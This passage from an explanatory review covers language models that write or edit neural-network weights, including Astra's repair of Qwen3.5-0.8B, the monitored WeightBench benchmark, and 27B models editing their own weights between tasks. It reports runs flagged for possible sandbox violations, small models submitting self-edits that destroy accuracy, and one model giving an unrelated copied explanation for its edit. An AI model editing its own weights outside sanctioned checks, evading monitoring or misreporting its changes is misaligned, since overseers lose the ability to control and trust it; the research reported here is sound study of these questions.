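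The largest network that Astra wrote has 1.5 million weights and plays Go on a 9 by 9 board. Astra used Python for this task, and its players were much stronger when it got feedback from running the network. Against two small PPO-trained networks, its player won 54 to 55% of games without feedback and 81 to 84% with feedback from 50 passes. Against a trained network of the same size, it won 26 to 43% without feedback and 70 to 79% with it. Maier notes that nobody tested these networks against an established Go program or against the same strategy written as ordinary code.

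### Translating rules into weights

KBANN, a method from 1994, converts logical rules into the structure and starting weights of a network. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles programs into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer.

For example, a RASP program can compute, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It marks every "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, selects all positions up to the current one, and averages their marks. Tracr turns the marking into feed-forward weights, and the selecting and averaging into an attention head. Researchers built Tracr to produce networks whose workings they already know, so they can test whether their methods for interpreting networks give the right answer.

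Tracr uses fixed rules to translate a program that a person has written. Astra also has to come up with the strategy, and its translation may contain mistakes. But if Astra is translating a program too, it should have trouble with tasks that no short program can do, such as recognising handwritten digits.

The Turing researchers tested this by asking Astra for a digit classifier under the same conditions as the games, without tools or images. Over three attempts, Astra's networks classified 49.6% of 10,000 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A very simple method, which compares each image with the average picture of each digit, scored 82.0%. A trained network of the same design scored 96.7%.

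The detectors Astra designed for strokes, loops and bars recognised 74 to 86% of the 0s and 1s but only 17 to 23% of the 9s. The other two methods learned from thousands of images and Astra saw none, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The test therefore measures how well a verbal idea of what digits look like works without data, as well as how hard it is to write the weights.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) is a larger study with 20 families of unpublished games. Language models received each game's source code without the levels used for testing. They wrote either a Python program or the weights of a network with a fixed design and 57,289 parameters. In a further condition, they could design the network themselves. The table gives the results after feedback for the four strongest models, including Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and for a network trained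 on the levels the models could see.

| Player | Test episodes solved |
|---|---|
| Python program | 97–100% |
| Network designed and written by the model | 68–90% |
| Fixed network with written weights | 33–56% |
| Fixed network with learned weights | At most 11% |

The written weights beat the learned ones by a wide margin, but Lehmann cautions that this mainly reflects a difference in available information. The language models could read the rules in the source code, while the learning algorithm had only 15 to 30 starting positions per game family. The written weights were also much more robust to changes in the game's appearance.

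When the models designed their own networks, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls these networks "programs in network form". They solved 79% of episodes, while actual programs with similar limits on loops and computation solved 91%. Lehmann's rules prohibited fitting and search, which may have led the models to design networks like these.

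One reason to write a network instead of a program is that training might improve it further, but in Lehmann's study the first PPO update to the fixed network removed most of its success. Random changes of the same size did too. The written weights depend on precise values, and a coarser number format changed the decisions of 11 out of 60 networks. Lehmann then asked three models for weights that could tolerate more noise. Two of them produced weights that tolerated about 10,000 times more, but PPO's first update to the new weights was also larger and still removed most of the networks' success.

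### The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B

The most widely reported MIT result is a change to a trained language model. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, can write a long chain of thought before it answers, but it often repeats the same few lines until it reaches the token limit. Qwen warns about this in the model's documentation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit, and it scored 7.9%.

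Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics without training it. Astra had the weights loaded in Python and could make up to 50 passes. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed its method from the logs:

1. **Find a direction linked to looping.** Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, in which one text makes progress on a problem and the other goes round in circles. It ran them through Qwen and averaged the hidden states at one layer for each kind of text. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the direction u.
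2. **Measure each unit's contribution.** Every feed-forward block in this model has 3,584 units. When a unit is active, it adds a multiple of its own column of 1,024 weights, w, to the hidden state. The number uᵀw is the amount of u in that column.
3. **Reverse that contribution.** Astra applied the weakening edit introduced earlier to chosen columns only, replacing each w with w − α(uᵀw)u. An α of 1 removes the contribution, and an α of 6 makes the unit push in the opposite direction, five times as hard as before. For example, if u points along the first coordinate, a column that begins (2, 5) becomes (−10, 5).
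4. **Choose the units and α by trial and error.** Astra tested different versions on practice problems.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Practice problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | About 9% |
| A random direction | 12.5% |
| All units, α = 1 | 33% |
| All units, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 units per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The last of these became the final edit. It covers 64 columns of 1,024 weights in each of two layers, for a total of 131,072 weights (about 0.016% of the model). Finding the direction took 15 minutes, and choosing the columns and the value of α took about eight hours.

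| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |

The edit let the model finish its answers but didn't teach it any mathematics. The original model could hardly have scored much higher, whatever it knew, because 93% of its answers were cut off. The improvement in following instructions fits this explanation, since looping affects every kind of task. The MIT team also gave Astra the same job with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and the best score was 7.7%, up from 6.8%. They concluded that an edit could remove an obstacle to an existing ability but couldn't add a new ability.

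Changing a setting has a similar effect and leaves the weights as they are. Qwen3.5-0.8B comes with its long "thinking" mode switched off. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), an independent rerun found that the unedited model scores 44 to 52% on MATH-500 with thinking switched on and the same token limit.

It's also unclear how reliably Astra could repeat the repair. The MIT team ran it once for each budget of passes. With 25 passes instead of 50, the edited model scored only 14.1% on MATH-500, and it did worse at following instructions than the version Astra made with 10 passes.

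### Other ways to make the same repair

Once the direction u is known, what remains is to choose a list of numbers, v, that sets how much of u each unit should add or remove. Barry noticed that this is a linear program, a standard kind of problem in which one minimises a sum subject to linear constraints. If h is the list of unit activities for a token, the edit adds v · h times u to that token's hidden state. Barry looked for the smallest v for which

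- v · h ≤ −δ for tokens deep inside a loop, so that the edit pushes them away from looping, and
- |v · h| ≤ ε for tokens in productive reasoning, so that the edit barely affects them.

Real data never satisfies every constraint exactly, so the program penalizes each violation. Measuring the size of v by the sum of the absolute values of its entries makes most of them zero, so solving the program also selects the units. Each run takes about a minute. Barry kept only eight units per layer and tried both Astra's direction and one that a simple repetition detector found in the model's own output, with no language model involved in the edit.

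| | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

Changing the weights may not be necessary either. Barry reports that a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that software adds to the hidden states while the model runs, has the same effect. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026), from a group at the University of California, San Diego, showed that Astra's edit is mathematically a special case of steering in which the strength depends on what the model is processing. The paper adds that the prompt had named looping as a possible problem but didn't suggest a solution.

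The San Diego group does credit Astra with one good choice, which was to use directions from short, made-up texts. These worked substantially better than directions from Qwen's real output. Barry's results suggest the same, though the difference was smaller.

*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) compared the edit with ordinary training, which the MIT team hadn't done. Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients, using the model's own correct solutions. Changing between 140 and 139,750 weights took two to nine minutes on one graphics chip. At the full limit of 32,768 tokens, the full-strength versions scored about 45.6% on MATH-500, compared with 52.1% for Astra's edit in the same tests. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, they scored 39.5% and Astra's edit scored 6.7%.

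Syed then combined Astra's edit with a half-strength version of the trained one. The combination scored 62.2% at the full limit and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. So Astra's edit made improvements that this form of training had not, and vice versa. This is better evidence that such edits are useful than the original jump from 7.9%, because it compares them with a serious alternative.

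Goedecke argues that a competent researcher would have followed the same steps as Astra. That seems right, since each step is a known technique. An AI system that can make such a repair unaided is still useful, but the skill is closer to ordinary research on neural networks than to a direct understanding of 800 million numbers.

### A wider test

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a benchmark of 42 tasks on networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion weights. AI agents work in a closed environment that is monitored for gradient descent and for unauthorised runs of the network, which would let them find an edit by trial and error. The score rises with the improvement an agent achieves and falls if the edit damages other abilities. An edit that achieves the largest possible improvement but lowers performance on other tests by 10% scores at most 0.8 out of 1.

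| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Writing networks from scratch | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Repairing networks | 0.40 | 0.57 (9 of 13 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compressing networks without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The agents could write small networks but mostly failed to repair language models without harming them. They were also poor at recognising impossible edits. Some requests were for a skill that the model had but couldn't use, like Qwen's mathematics, while others were for knowledge it had never acquired. The Claude models scored about 0.5 at telling the two apart, the same as guessing. An agent with this weakness might keep editing a model to bring out an ability that the model doesn't have.

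These scores are lower bounds. The environment gave zero to any run it flagged for a possible violation, including 11 of Claude Opus 5.5's 77 runs, and nobody had yet reviewed the flagged runs. For half the tasks, the known solution also relies on access that the agents didn't have, such as gradient-based fitting. Some of these tasks may be impossible to solve from the weights alone.

### A new optimiser or a compiler

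Takehi and colleagues predict that language models will take over much of the work of optimisers such as Adam, the standard version of gradient descent. A more modest reading of their work is that the models design a program and translate it into weights, much as a compiler would, and otherwise apply known methods for analysing networks.

The modest reading explains most of the results. The Breakout network converts exactly into a short program, and the weights in Lehmann's written networks are mostly zeros and round numbers. Performance drops on handwritten digits, where the rules are hard to state. The Qwen repair used a standard recipe and hours of testing. The modest reading also explains why writing weights has had little practical value so far. In the direct comparisons, the same models wrote programs that played better than their networks. Goedecke compares writing weights to writing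 machine code by hand instead of compiling it from source code.

This explanation doesn't account for every result. The car controller was a trained network, and Astra repaired it from raw numbers with no program to copy and no chance to test the edit. Syed's combined edit did better than either part alone. Between July and September 2026, models went from barely able to write a working Breakout network to writing a good one, so their current limits may not last long.

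Cost is another obstacle to replacing optimisers. The Turing researchers point out that running a frontier model to write a network may cost more than training the network, especially at the small sizes tested here. A large language model would be far too big for this approach, because Astra would have to write out billions of numbers that no short program can generate.

Kim avoided that problem by having a language model write a program that produces the numbers. The program turned statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text into tables that make up 97% of a new language model's stored data. Gradient descent then trained the remaining 103 million weights. The finished model predicted ordinary text better than a model with the same number of trained weights and no tables, with 11% lower perplexity. Nearly all of the information in the weights came from data rather than from the language model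 that wrote the program.

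## Language models that edit their own weights

Astra edited networks much smaller than itself. In three other experiments from November 2026, open models with 27 billion weights edited themselves. In a fourth, the editor was Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model whose looping Astra had repaired. None of these experiments used gradient descent, but SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, does.

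All four experiments produced edited models that scored higher on new problems. In at least two, nearly all of the gain came from replies that now finished within a token limit. None of the experiments showed that an edited model is better at editing weights.

### The editing loop

The 27B experiments follow the same basic loop:

1. The model attempts practice problems, and software grades the results.
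2. The model studies its failures. It can compare its hidden states on good and bad answers, such as answers that finished and answers that ran out of tokens.
3. It writes code that builds an edit to its weights.
4. Software tests the edited model on problems that the model couldn't read while writing the edit. In one experiment the software then accepts or rejects the edit. In the other two, the model sees the result and decides whether to submit the edit or withdraw it.

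All three experiments give the model a ready-made function for the edit W' = W − αuuᵀW, introduced earlier. Suppose u = (1, 0), α = 0.5, and W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3):

```
uuᵀ  = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]
uuᵀW = [[2, 1], [0, 0]]
W'   = [[2, 1], [0, 3]] − 0.5 × [[2, 1], [0, 0]]
     = [[1, 0.5], [0, 3]]
```

For the input (1, 1), W gives (3, 3) and W' gives (1.5, 3). The edit halved the output along u and left the rest unchanged.

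In general, the edit multiplies the output along u by 1 − α, so it can also reverse or amplify a direction. The models used it in all three ways:

| α | Output along u changes by a factor of | Where a model used it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | Layer 8, to help a mathematics model finish its answers |
| 5 | −4 | Layer 63, for the same purpose |
| −10 | 11 | Layer 16, to shorten a household agent's replies |

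### Five generations of SELFWRITE

Zhang and Li call the method outlined earlier SELFWRITE. In each generation, Qwen3.8-27B answers 500 new mathematics problems four times each, then examines the results in eight editing sessions, each with up to 30 rounds of tool use. An edit to a matrix can have a rank of at most 64 and an overall size of at most 10% of the matrix's. SELFWRITE adds the best of the eight edits to the weights if the edited model beats the current one on the gate set, where each score is based on 2,000 answers (four to each of 500 problems).

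| Generation | Gate accuracy | Extra correct answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.95% | |
| 1 | 75.15% | 24 |
| 2 | 75.65% | 10 |
| 3 | 75.75% | 2 |
| 4 | 76.45% | 14 |
| 5 | 76.45% | 0 |

The fifth generation kept no edit, so the final model contains four.

On the 500-problem test set, which the loop never uses, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. The model answered each problem four times, so its correct answers rose by 29, from 1,526 to 1,555 out of 2,000. The number of problems it solved at least once rose from 413 to 424. Each answer was limited to 16,384 tokens.

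Zhang and Li report one run of the experiment and give no interval for the gain on the test set. Their software calculates a 95% interval for every candidate on the gate set and shows it to later sessions, but the paper doesn't report these intervals for the accepted edits.

### How choosing the best edit inflates the gain

If none of the eight candidates in the first generation has any effect, the current model and the eight edited ones are equally good, and chance determines which scores highest on the gate set. Eight times out of nine it will be an edited model, and the software will merge a useless edit.

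The winner's score will also be too high. If a model's score on the gate set typically varies by half a percentage point between runs, the best of eight useless edits will, on average, look about 0.7 points better than it is. The gains in the second, third and fourth generations were no larger than that.

Reusing the gate set lets this luck build up. SELFWRITE grades every generation on the same problems with the same random seed, so a lucky winner keeps its score and the next candidate has to be better or luckier. Over five generations, the software can test 40 candidates. Under the same assumption, the best of 40 useless edits would look about 1.1 points better than it is. The gate gain was 2.50 points and the test gain was 1.45, and selection could produce a gap of about that size (1.05 points).

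In later sessions, the editor also sees which gate problems earlier candidates fixed or broke, identified only by number, so it gets some information about the gate set.

The 1.45-point gain on the test set is free of this bias, but it is small enough that chance could explain much of it. In a similar test described below, with nearly twice as many answers, the 95% intervals extend about 1.5 points in each direction, and an interval that wide around 1.45 would just include zero. The true interval could be narrower, because Qwen3.8-27B tends to get a given problem right every time or wrong every time.

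In the experiments with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a loose acceptance rule often let in bad edits. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first kept any edit that gained at least one correct answer on 64 practice questions. Accuracy on separate validation questions fell in more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit. Requiring a gain of at least three correct answers on 256 questions helped, but on competition problems, a third of the rounds that kept an edit still made the model worse.

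Ling and colleagues also measured how far the best runs differ from ordinary ones. Before the search began, they picked certain runs to test regardless of the outcome.

| Gain on the test set, in percentage points | Three best of 24 runs | Average of six runs picked in advance |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 42 to 49 | 24.7 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 15 to 18 | 7.7 |

The researchers confirmed on new problems that the best runs had improved the models, but someone who runs the method once should expect about half as much improvement.

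### Self-rewriting and the decision to withdraw

Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B sessions in which it could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times, with many problems in each run. Every session started from the base weights.

In the version that produced the largest gains, the researchers set aside 300 practice problems that the model could neither read nor use. When the model wanted to submit an edit, software tested the edit once on 256 of these problems, and the model saw the result before it decided whether to go ahead. It withdrew the edit in five of the first eight sessions.

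| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems (limit of 4,096 tokens) | Gain on 490 new problems (limit of 16,384 tokens), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | One direction reversed in layer 63 | +6.6 | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 3, 4, 7 | None kept | | Withdrew |
| 5 | Decay rate changed in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdrew |
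| 6 | Decay rate changed in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrew |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

The edit from session 8 raised accuracy on the new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model answered each problem eight times, and 439 answers were right only with the edit, while 182 were right only without it. Choosing the best of three submitted edits can't explain a difference this large, especially because the researchers fixed the test in advance and no session had seen the problems.

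The 48 linear-attention layers keep a running memory of the text. This edit adds the same number to one setting in each of them, rather than applying a projection. The model's explanation is that the change makes the memory fade faster, so that long reasoning is less likely to get stuck. This is plausible but untested. Many of Qwen3.5-0.8B's best self-edits also changed how fast the memory in such a layer fades.

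The check on reserved problems is only a rough filter. Sessions 1 and 8 got the same result on it, yet their final gains were 0.5 and 6.6 points. The check has a standard error of 1.2 points and uses the shorter token limit.

Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But this depended on the order of the sessions. Each submitted edit replaces the previous one, and the software compares it only with the base model. If session 1 had come after session 8, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 57.8%. Three edits of different quality would come in order from worst to best one time in six by chance.

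An earlier version of the experiment had no reserved problems. In one session with a limit of 16,384 tokens, each test took so long that the model ran only a few, and it withdrew its edit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it ran far more tests and submitted the edit to layer 8. In the model's own tests on 39 practice problems, this edit raised accuracy from 22.4% to 29.6%. On the 490 new problems, with the longer limit, it raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, from 57.2% to 58.3%. The different limits make these gains hard to compare, but the gain on the practice problems may also be inflated because the model used them to find the edit.

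### The repair of a damaged copy

The damage experiment mentioned earlier tests whether a model can find a fault that is known to exist. Fan and colleagues made a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of a feed-forward matrix in layer 30 with random numbers that had 200 times the spread of the matrix's own weights. The damaged copy solved no problems. The researchers told the intact model only that some values in a copy of its weights were corrupt.

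The model first suspected the earliest layers because the numbers in the copy's hidden states grew sharply from layer to layer, but its edits there didn't help. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model wrote code to reduce every weight above 15 times the median to that limit, and applied it to the damaged matrix and 19 healthy ones.

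| Version | Accuracy on 200 new problems (limit of 16,384 tokens) |
|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0.0% |
| With the model's full repair | 33.0% |
| With only the damaged matrix repaired | 55.0% |

So the model found the right matrix, but its unnecessary changes to the others made the recovery much smaller. The repair also raised accuracy on six sets of image problems from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the model had tested it only on text. The undamaged model scored 84.3% on the same problems.

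The fault was easy to detect, since an ordinary program that looks for unusually large weights could have found it. The researchers chose severe damage because noise at 20 or 60 times the normal spread barely affected the model. A fault that spreads small errors over many matrices would be a harder test.

### A household agent that edits itself between tasks

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to an agent that acts over many steps. The agent, again Qwen3.5-27B, works in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. It gives one command at a time and has 50 steps to finish. Each reply can have at most 512 tokens, including the agent's reasoning.

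The unedited agent gave no command on 45.9% of its steps because it was still reasoning when it reached the limit. The harness then put the last 30 characters of the unfinished reply into the next prompt as if they were the command, which made the agent more likely to waste the next step too. The agent wasted 27% of the steps that came after a successful one, and 80% of those that came after six or more wasted steps in a row.

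The researchers call the periods of work "days" and the editing sessions "nights". Each night, the agent got a record of 128 practice tasks. It could request up to 20 rounds of tests and one final check on 256 reserved tasks. It kept an edit on only one of four nights.

That night, the agent compared its hidden states for short replies with those for replies that had run over. It first tried to remove the difference in two late layers, with no clear effect. When it moved to layer 16, the replies got slightly longer, so it reversed the sign. It then tried several strengths and settled on α = −10. The night's work took 7.7 hours on one GPU.

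With this edit, the agent completed 45.2% of new tasks, compared with 41.6% without it (95% interval for the gain 1.9 to 5.2 points). It did better on 60% of the tasks and worse on 29%. Wasted steps fell to 39.5%. These figures come from 48 runs of each task with new random seeds. The researchers planned this larger test after finding the results of an earlier test of the same edit, with eight runs per task, too noisy.

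On the fourth night, another edit seemed to raise the number of tasks completed in the agent's own tests, but it did not improve results on the reserved tasks, and the agent withdrew it.

### New ability or fewer unfinished replies

| | SELFWRITE | Self-rewriting | Household agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-27B |
| Attempts | 5 generations | 8 sessions | 4 nights |
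| Edits kept | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Next attempt starts from | The edited model | The base model | The edited model |
| Token limit in the final test | 16,384 per answer | 16,384 per answer | 512 per step |
| Result on new problems | 76.30% to 77.75% | 57.2% to 63.8% | 41.6% to 45.2% |
| 95% interval for the gain | Not given | 5.0 to 8.1 | 1.9 to 5.2 |

In the self-rewriting experiment, an answer counts as wrong if the model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit. The model can therefore improve its score by finishing more answers or by getting more of the finished ones right. Dividing the number of correct answers by the number of finished ones isolates the second effect.

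| | Base model | Edit from session 2 | Edit from session 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that finish | 66.4% | 71.2% | 73.9% |
| Answers that are correct | 57.2% | 61.3% | 63.8% |
| Correct answers as a share of finished ones | 86% | 86% | 86% |

The edited models finish more answers than the base model, and 86% of finished answers are correct in both cases. The problems that the base model fails to finish are probably harder than average, so the unchanged accuracy could reflect a slight improvement, but there is no sign of new mathematical ability.

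Some of this gain might disappear with a higher token limit, which Fan and colleagues didn't test. A third of the base model's answers ran out of tokens, but only 5.6% of all its answers ended in a loop. Most of the other cut-off answers were just long, and many might have finished with more tokens. The edit would still be useful for reaching the same answers with fewer tokens.

The household agent shows the same pattern. The average number of steps on which it gave a command rose by 9%, from 20.3 to 22.1 per task, and the number of tasks it completed also rose by 9%, as one would expect if it acted more often but chose its actions no better. Its token limit is so low that allowing longer replies, or asking for shorter reasoning in the prompt, might have helped as much, but the researchers didn't compare the edit with either alternative.

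In SELFWRITE, the model solved 11 more problems after editing, which Zhang and Li interpret as evidence that it can solve problems it previously missed. The same result could come from finishing more answers before reaching the limit, or partly from chance. Zhang and Li don't report how many answers reached the limit before and after editing, or what the four accepted edits changed, so it isn't possible to tell what caused the result.

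None of the three 27B experiments tested random edits as a control. Ling and colleagues ran that control with Qwen3.5-0.8B, using the same loop and acceptance rules. On GSM8K, the best result was 32.8% with random edits and 31.9% with the model's own. On MATH-500, the model's own edits reached 17.3%. Random edits brought no improvement in the same number of attempts and reached 13.6% with about 70% more.

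These results may not carry over to a larger model. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored only about 7% on MATH-500 because of looping, so any change that disrupts the loops can help a lot. A model that already gets three-quarters of its problems right has much less to gain from a random change. In Fan and colleagues' sessions, even most of the carefully chosen edits failed.

### Whether an edited model is a better editor

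Recursive self-improvement requires the edited model to write better edits than the original. In SELFWRITE, the edited model writes the next edit, but the gains didn't grow from one generation to the next. Later sessions can also read the programs and results of earlier ones, so even if the gains had grown, those records might have been the cause.

The household agent kept an edit on one of its two nights with the original weights and on neither of the next two nights. Two nights are too few to show that it had become a worse editor, but they provide no evidence that it had become a better one. The self-rewriting sessions can't show whether edits make a model better or worse at editing, because the editor always has the base weights.

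Ling and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. In one version, the edited model wrote each new edit. In another, the original model wrote all the edits, and only the model that solved the problems changed. The two versions did about equally well on average.

Repeated editing can still produce cumulative gains even if the editor doesn't improve. Ling and colleagues let some of the best models from the runs with the looser acceptance rule continue under the stricter one. Accuracy on MATH-500 reached 32.2%, compared with at most 22.0% for the starting models, but typical runs made little further progress.

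### Why smaller models fail

Fan and colleagues gave the same task and tools to smaller models from the same family:

- **2B.** The model never made an edit. About 90% of its code failed, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights".
- **4B.** It added random noise to its weights. In all 17 of its tests, the edited model solved nothing while the original solved 40 to 50% of the problems. It kept adding more edits and withdrew them only at the end.
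- **9B.** It also tried random changes, but tested them only on problems that it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any harm. It submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to 0%.

In the household experiment, the 9B model wrote 154 programs but never ran a test. It stored its test request in a variable and waited for a result.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. However, each smaller model had only one complete session of editing its own intact weights, and even the 27B model often failed. With more sessions, the smaller models might have succeeded occasionally.

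The results with Qwen3.5-0.8B suggest that the smaller models' main difficulty is running the experiment. Ling and colleagues' software handled most of this by listing the matrices, calculating statistics, offering seven kinds of edit, forcing the output into a valid format and testing every valid proposal. The model did little more than choose a matrix and some numbers.

Even then, the model's choices showed little understanding. When the software listed the matrices by layer, 62% of the valid edits went to the first layer, compared with only 2.9% when the list was shuffled. The explanation for one accepted edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", which the model had copied from a practice answer. Its most successful edit to the original weights raised accuracy on GSM8K from 11.8% to 61.0%. The stated purpose of that edit was to undo a multiplication by −1.979, but it multiplied by that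 number again.

So a small model can improve its own weights if other software tests the changes and discards most of the failures. The 27B models did more of the work themselves. They chose what to compare, changed their approach when a test failed, and often recognised that they had nothing worth submitting.

### What people supplied

People still designed much of the process. All three 27B experiments gave the model functions for finding the difference between two sets of hidden states and for weakening a direction. Zhang and Li's prompt also suggested combining them with the recipe described earlier.

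Fan and colleagues didn't tell the model which layer or direction to edit, but they told it how many of its answers had run out of tokens and how often its finished answers were right, which made the problem fairly obvious. They also advised it to test edits at several strengths and to keep only those that worked on problems it hadn't used to find them.

In the household experiment, the researchers also improved the testing rules between nights. On the first night, the agent typically compared two versions of itself on only 16 tasks, and it kept no edits. Fan and colleagues then required at least 64 tasks for short comparisons and had the software mark differences too small to distinguish from noise. The next night, the agent kept an edit, the only one it kept in the experiment. One success in three nights under the new rules isn't enough to show that the rules caused it, though the researchers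 partly credit them.

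## Changing weights through training data and learned update rules

A model that edits its weights directly has to specify which matrix to change and how. If it supplies training data instead, gradient descent determines the changes, so the model needs no information about where the network stores a fact, or even about whether it has weights.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model could, in principle, write any program that changes the system it runs in. The paper studies a narrower case in which the model supplies only data and settings, as in SEAL, the MIT method mentioned earlier.

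### How SEAL learns to write its own training data

Zweiger and colleagues call the material the model writes a self-edit. If a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of construction, a self-edit might include the statements "Construction began in about 1924" and "The bridge was still unfinished in 1930".

SEAL has two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop tests a single self-edit:

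1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
2. Software fine-tunes a low-rank adapter on the passage and the statements.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its accuracy is the score of the self-edit.

The outer loop uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. In each round, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the inner loop scores them. The outer loop then trains the model to write self-edits like the best one for each passage. Zweiger and colleagues first tried more common forms of reinforcement learning, including PPO, but found the training unstable.

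As Zhang and Li point out, SEAL discards the inner loop's weights after each test. The outer loop's lasting product is a model that writes better training material.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. In one version, the researchers trained the model on each passage separately. In the other, they trained it on 200 passages together and asked it all 974 questions.

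| Training material | Correct, one passage at a time | Correct, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and statements by the original model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and statements by the SEAL model | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, so the rewriting matters a great deal. The outer loop added another 7.3 points for single passages, enough to match the result with statements from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. With 200 passages it added 2.8 points, or about 27 questions.

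SEAL shows a model becoming better at changing itself, which the direct-editing experiments never did, but only for one narrow skill. The improvement slowed after two rounds, and much of it may come from a simple change of style, in which the trained model breaks a passage into more, and more detailed, separate facts. Prompting for longer self-edits also helped, although reinforcement learning still added a similar amount on top.

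The second experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The model chose from a list of ways of making more training examples from the given ones, such as rotating or flipping the grids, but wrote none itself. It also set the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and which tokens to train on.

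Llama-3.2-1B solved none of the eight test puzzles from a prompt alone. With five attempts per puzzle, it succeeded in 8 of 40 attempts (20%) when it chose its own settings, and in 29 of 40 (72.5%) after the outer loop. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, and a configuration designed by people solved all of them. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn to find settings that are known to exist, which is much easier than solving ARC in general.

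SEAL is slow because it fine-tunes and tests a model to score each self-edit. Each score takes 30 to 45 seconds, so trying 250 self-edits one after another would take two to three hours. By comparison, checking a mathematical answer against a known solution takes a fraction of a second.

SEAL also forgets what it learned earlier. When Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a stream of passages and kept every update, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell, though it never collapsed. They had not trained it to retain old information, and they suggest penalising self-edits that harm earlier results. Thousands of consecutive direct edits to a model's weights can cause similar damage, so using gradient descent to calculate the changes doesn't remove the problem.

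### Self-generated problems with an outside check

Each passage in SEAL comes with questions and correct answers that people wrote. *Absolute Zero* (2025) instead has a model write programming puzzles and uses a Python interpreter to work out the answers.

For example, the model might propose a program that reverses a word and then adds the word's original first letter, with "cat" as the input. Software runs the program and records the output, "tacc". It rejects programs that crash, do something unsafe or give a different result each time. The same model then solves three kinds of puzzle:

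- *Deduction*: given the program and "cat", predict the output.
- *Abduction*: given the program and "tacc", find an input that produces it.
- *Induction*: given several inputs and outputs, write the program.

The model earns one reward for correct solutions and another for proposing problems of the right difficulty. Proposing a problem that it solves in two of eight attempts earns 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, while proposing one that it never or always solves earns nothing. As the model improves, it therefore has to propose harder problems to earn the same reward.

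With this method, a 7-billion-weight coding model from the Qwen2.5 family gained an average of about 5 percentage points on coding tests and 15 on mathematics tests. The "zero" in the name refers only to the training problems in this stage, since the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code.

The interpreter is essential because a model that grades its own answers can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15, but the model answers 12 in six of ten attempts and 15 in the other four. If the software treats the most common answer as correct, it rewards 12, and after training the model may answer 12 nine times out of ten. Measured by how often its answers agree, the model has improved. A check that computes the answer would reward 15 instead.

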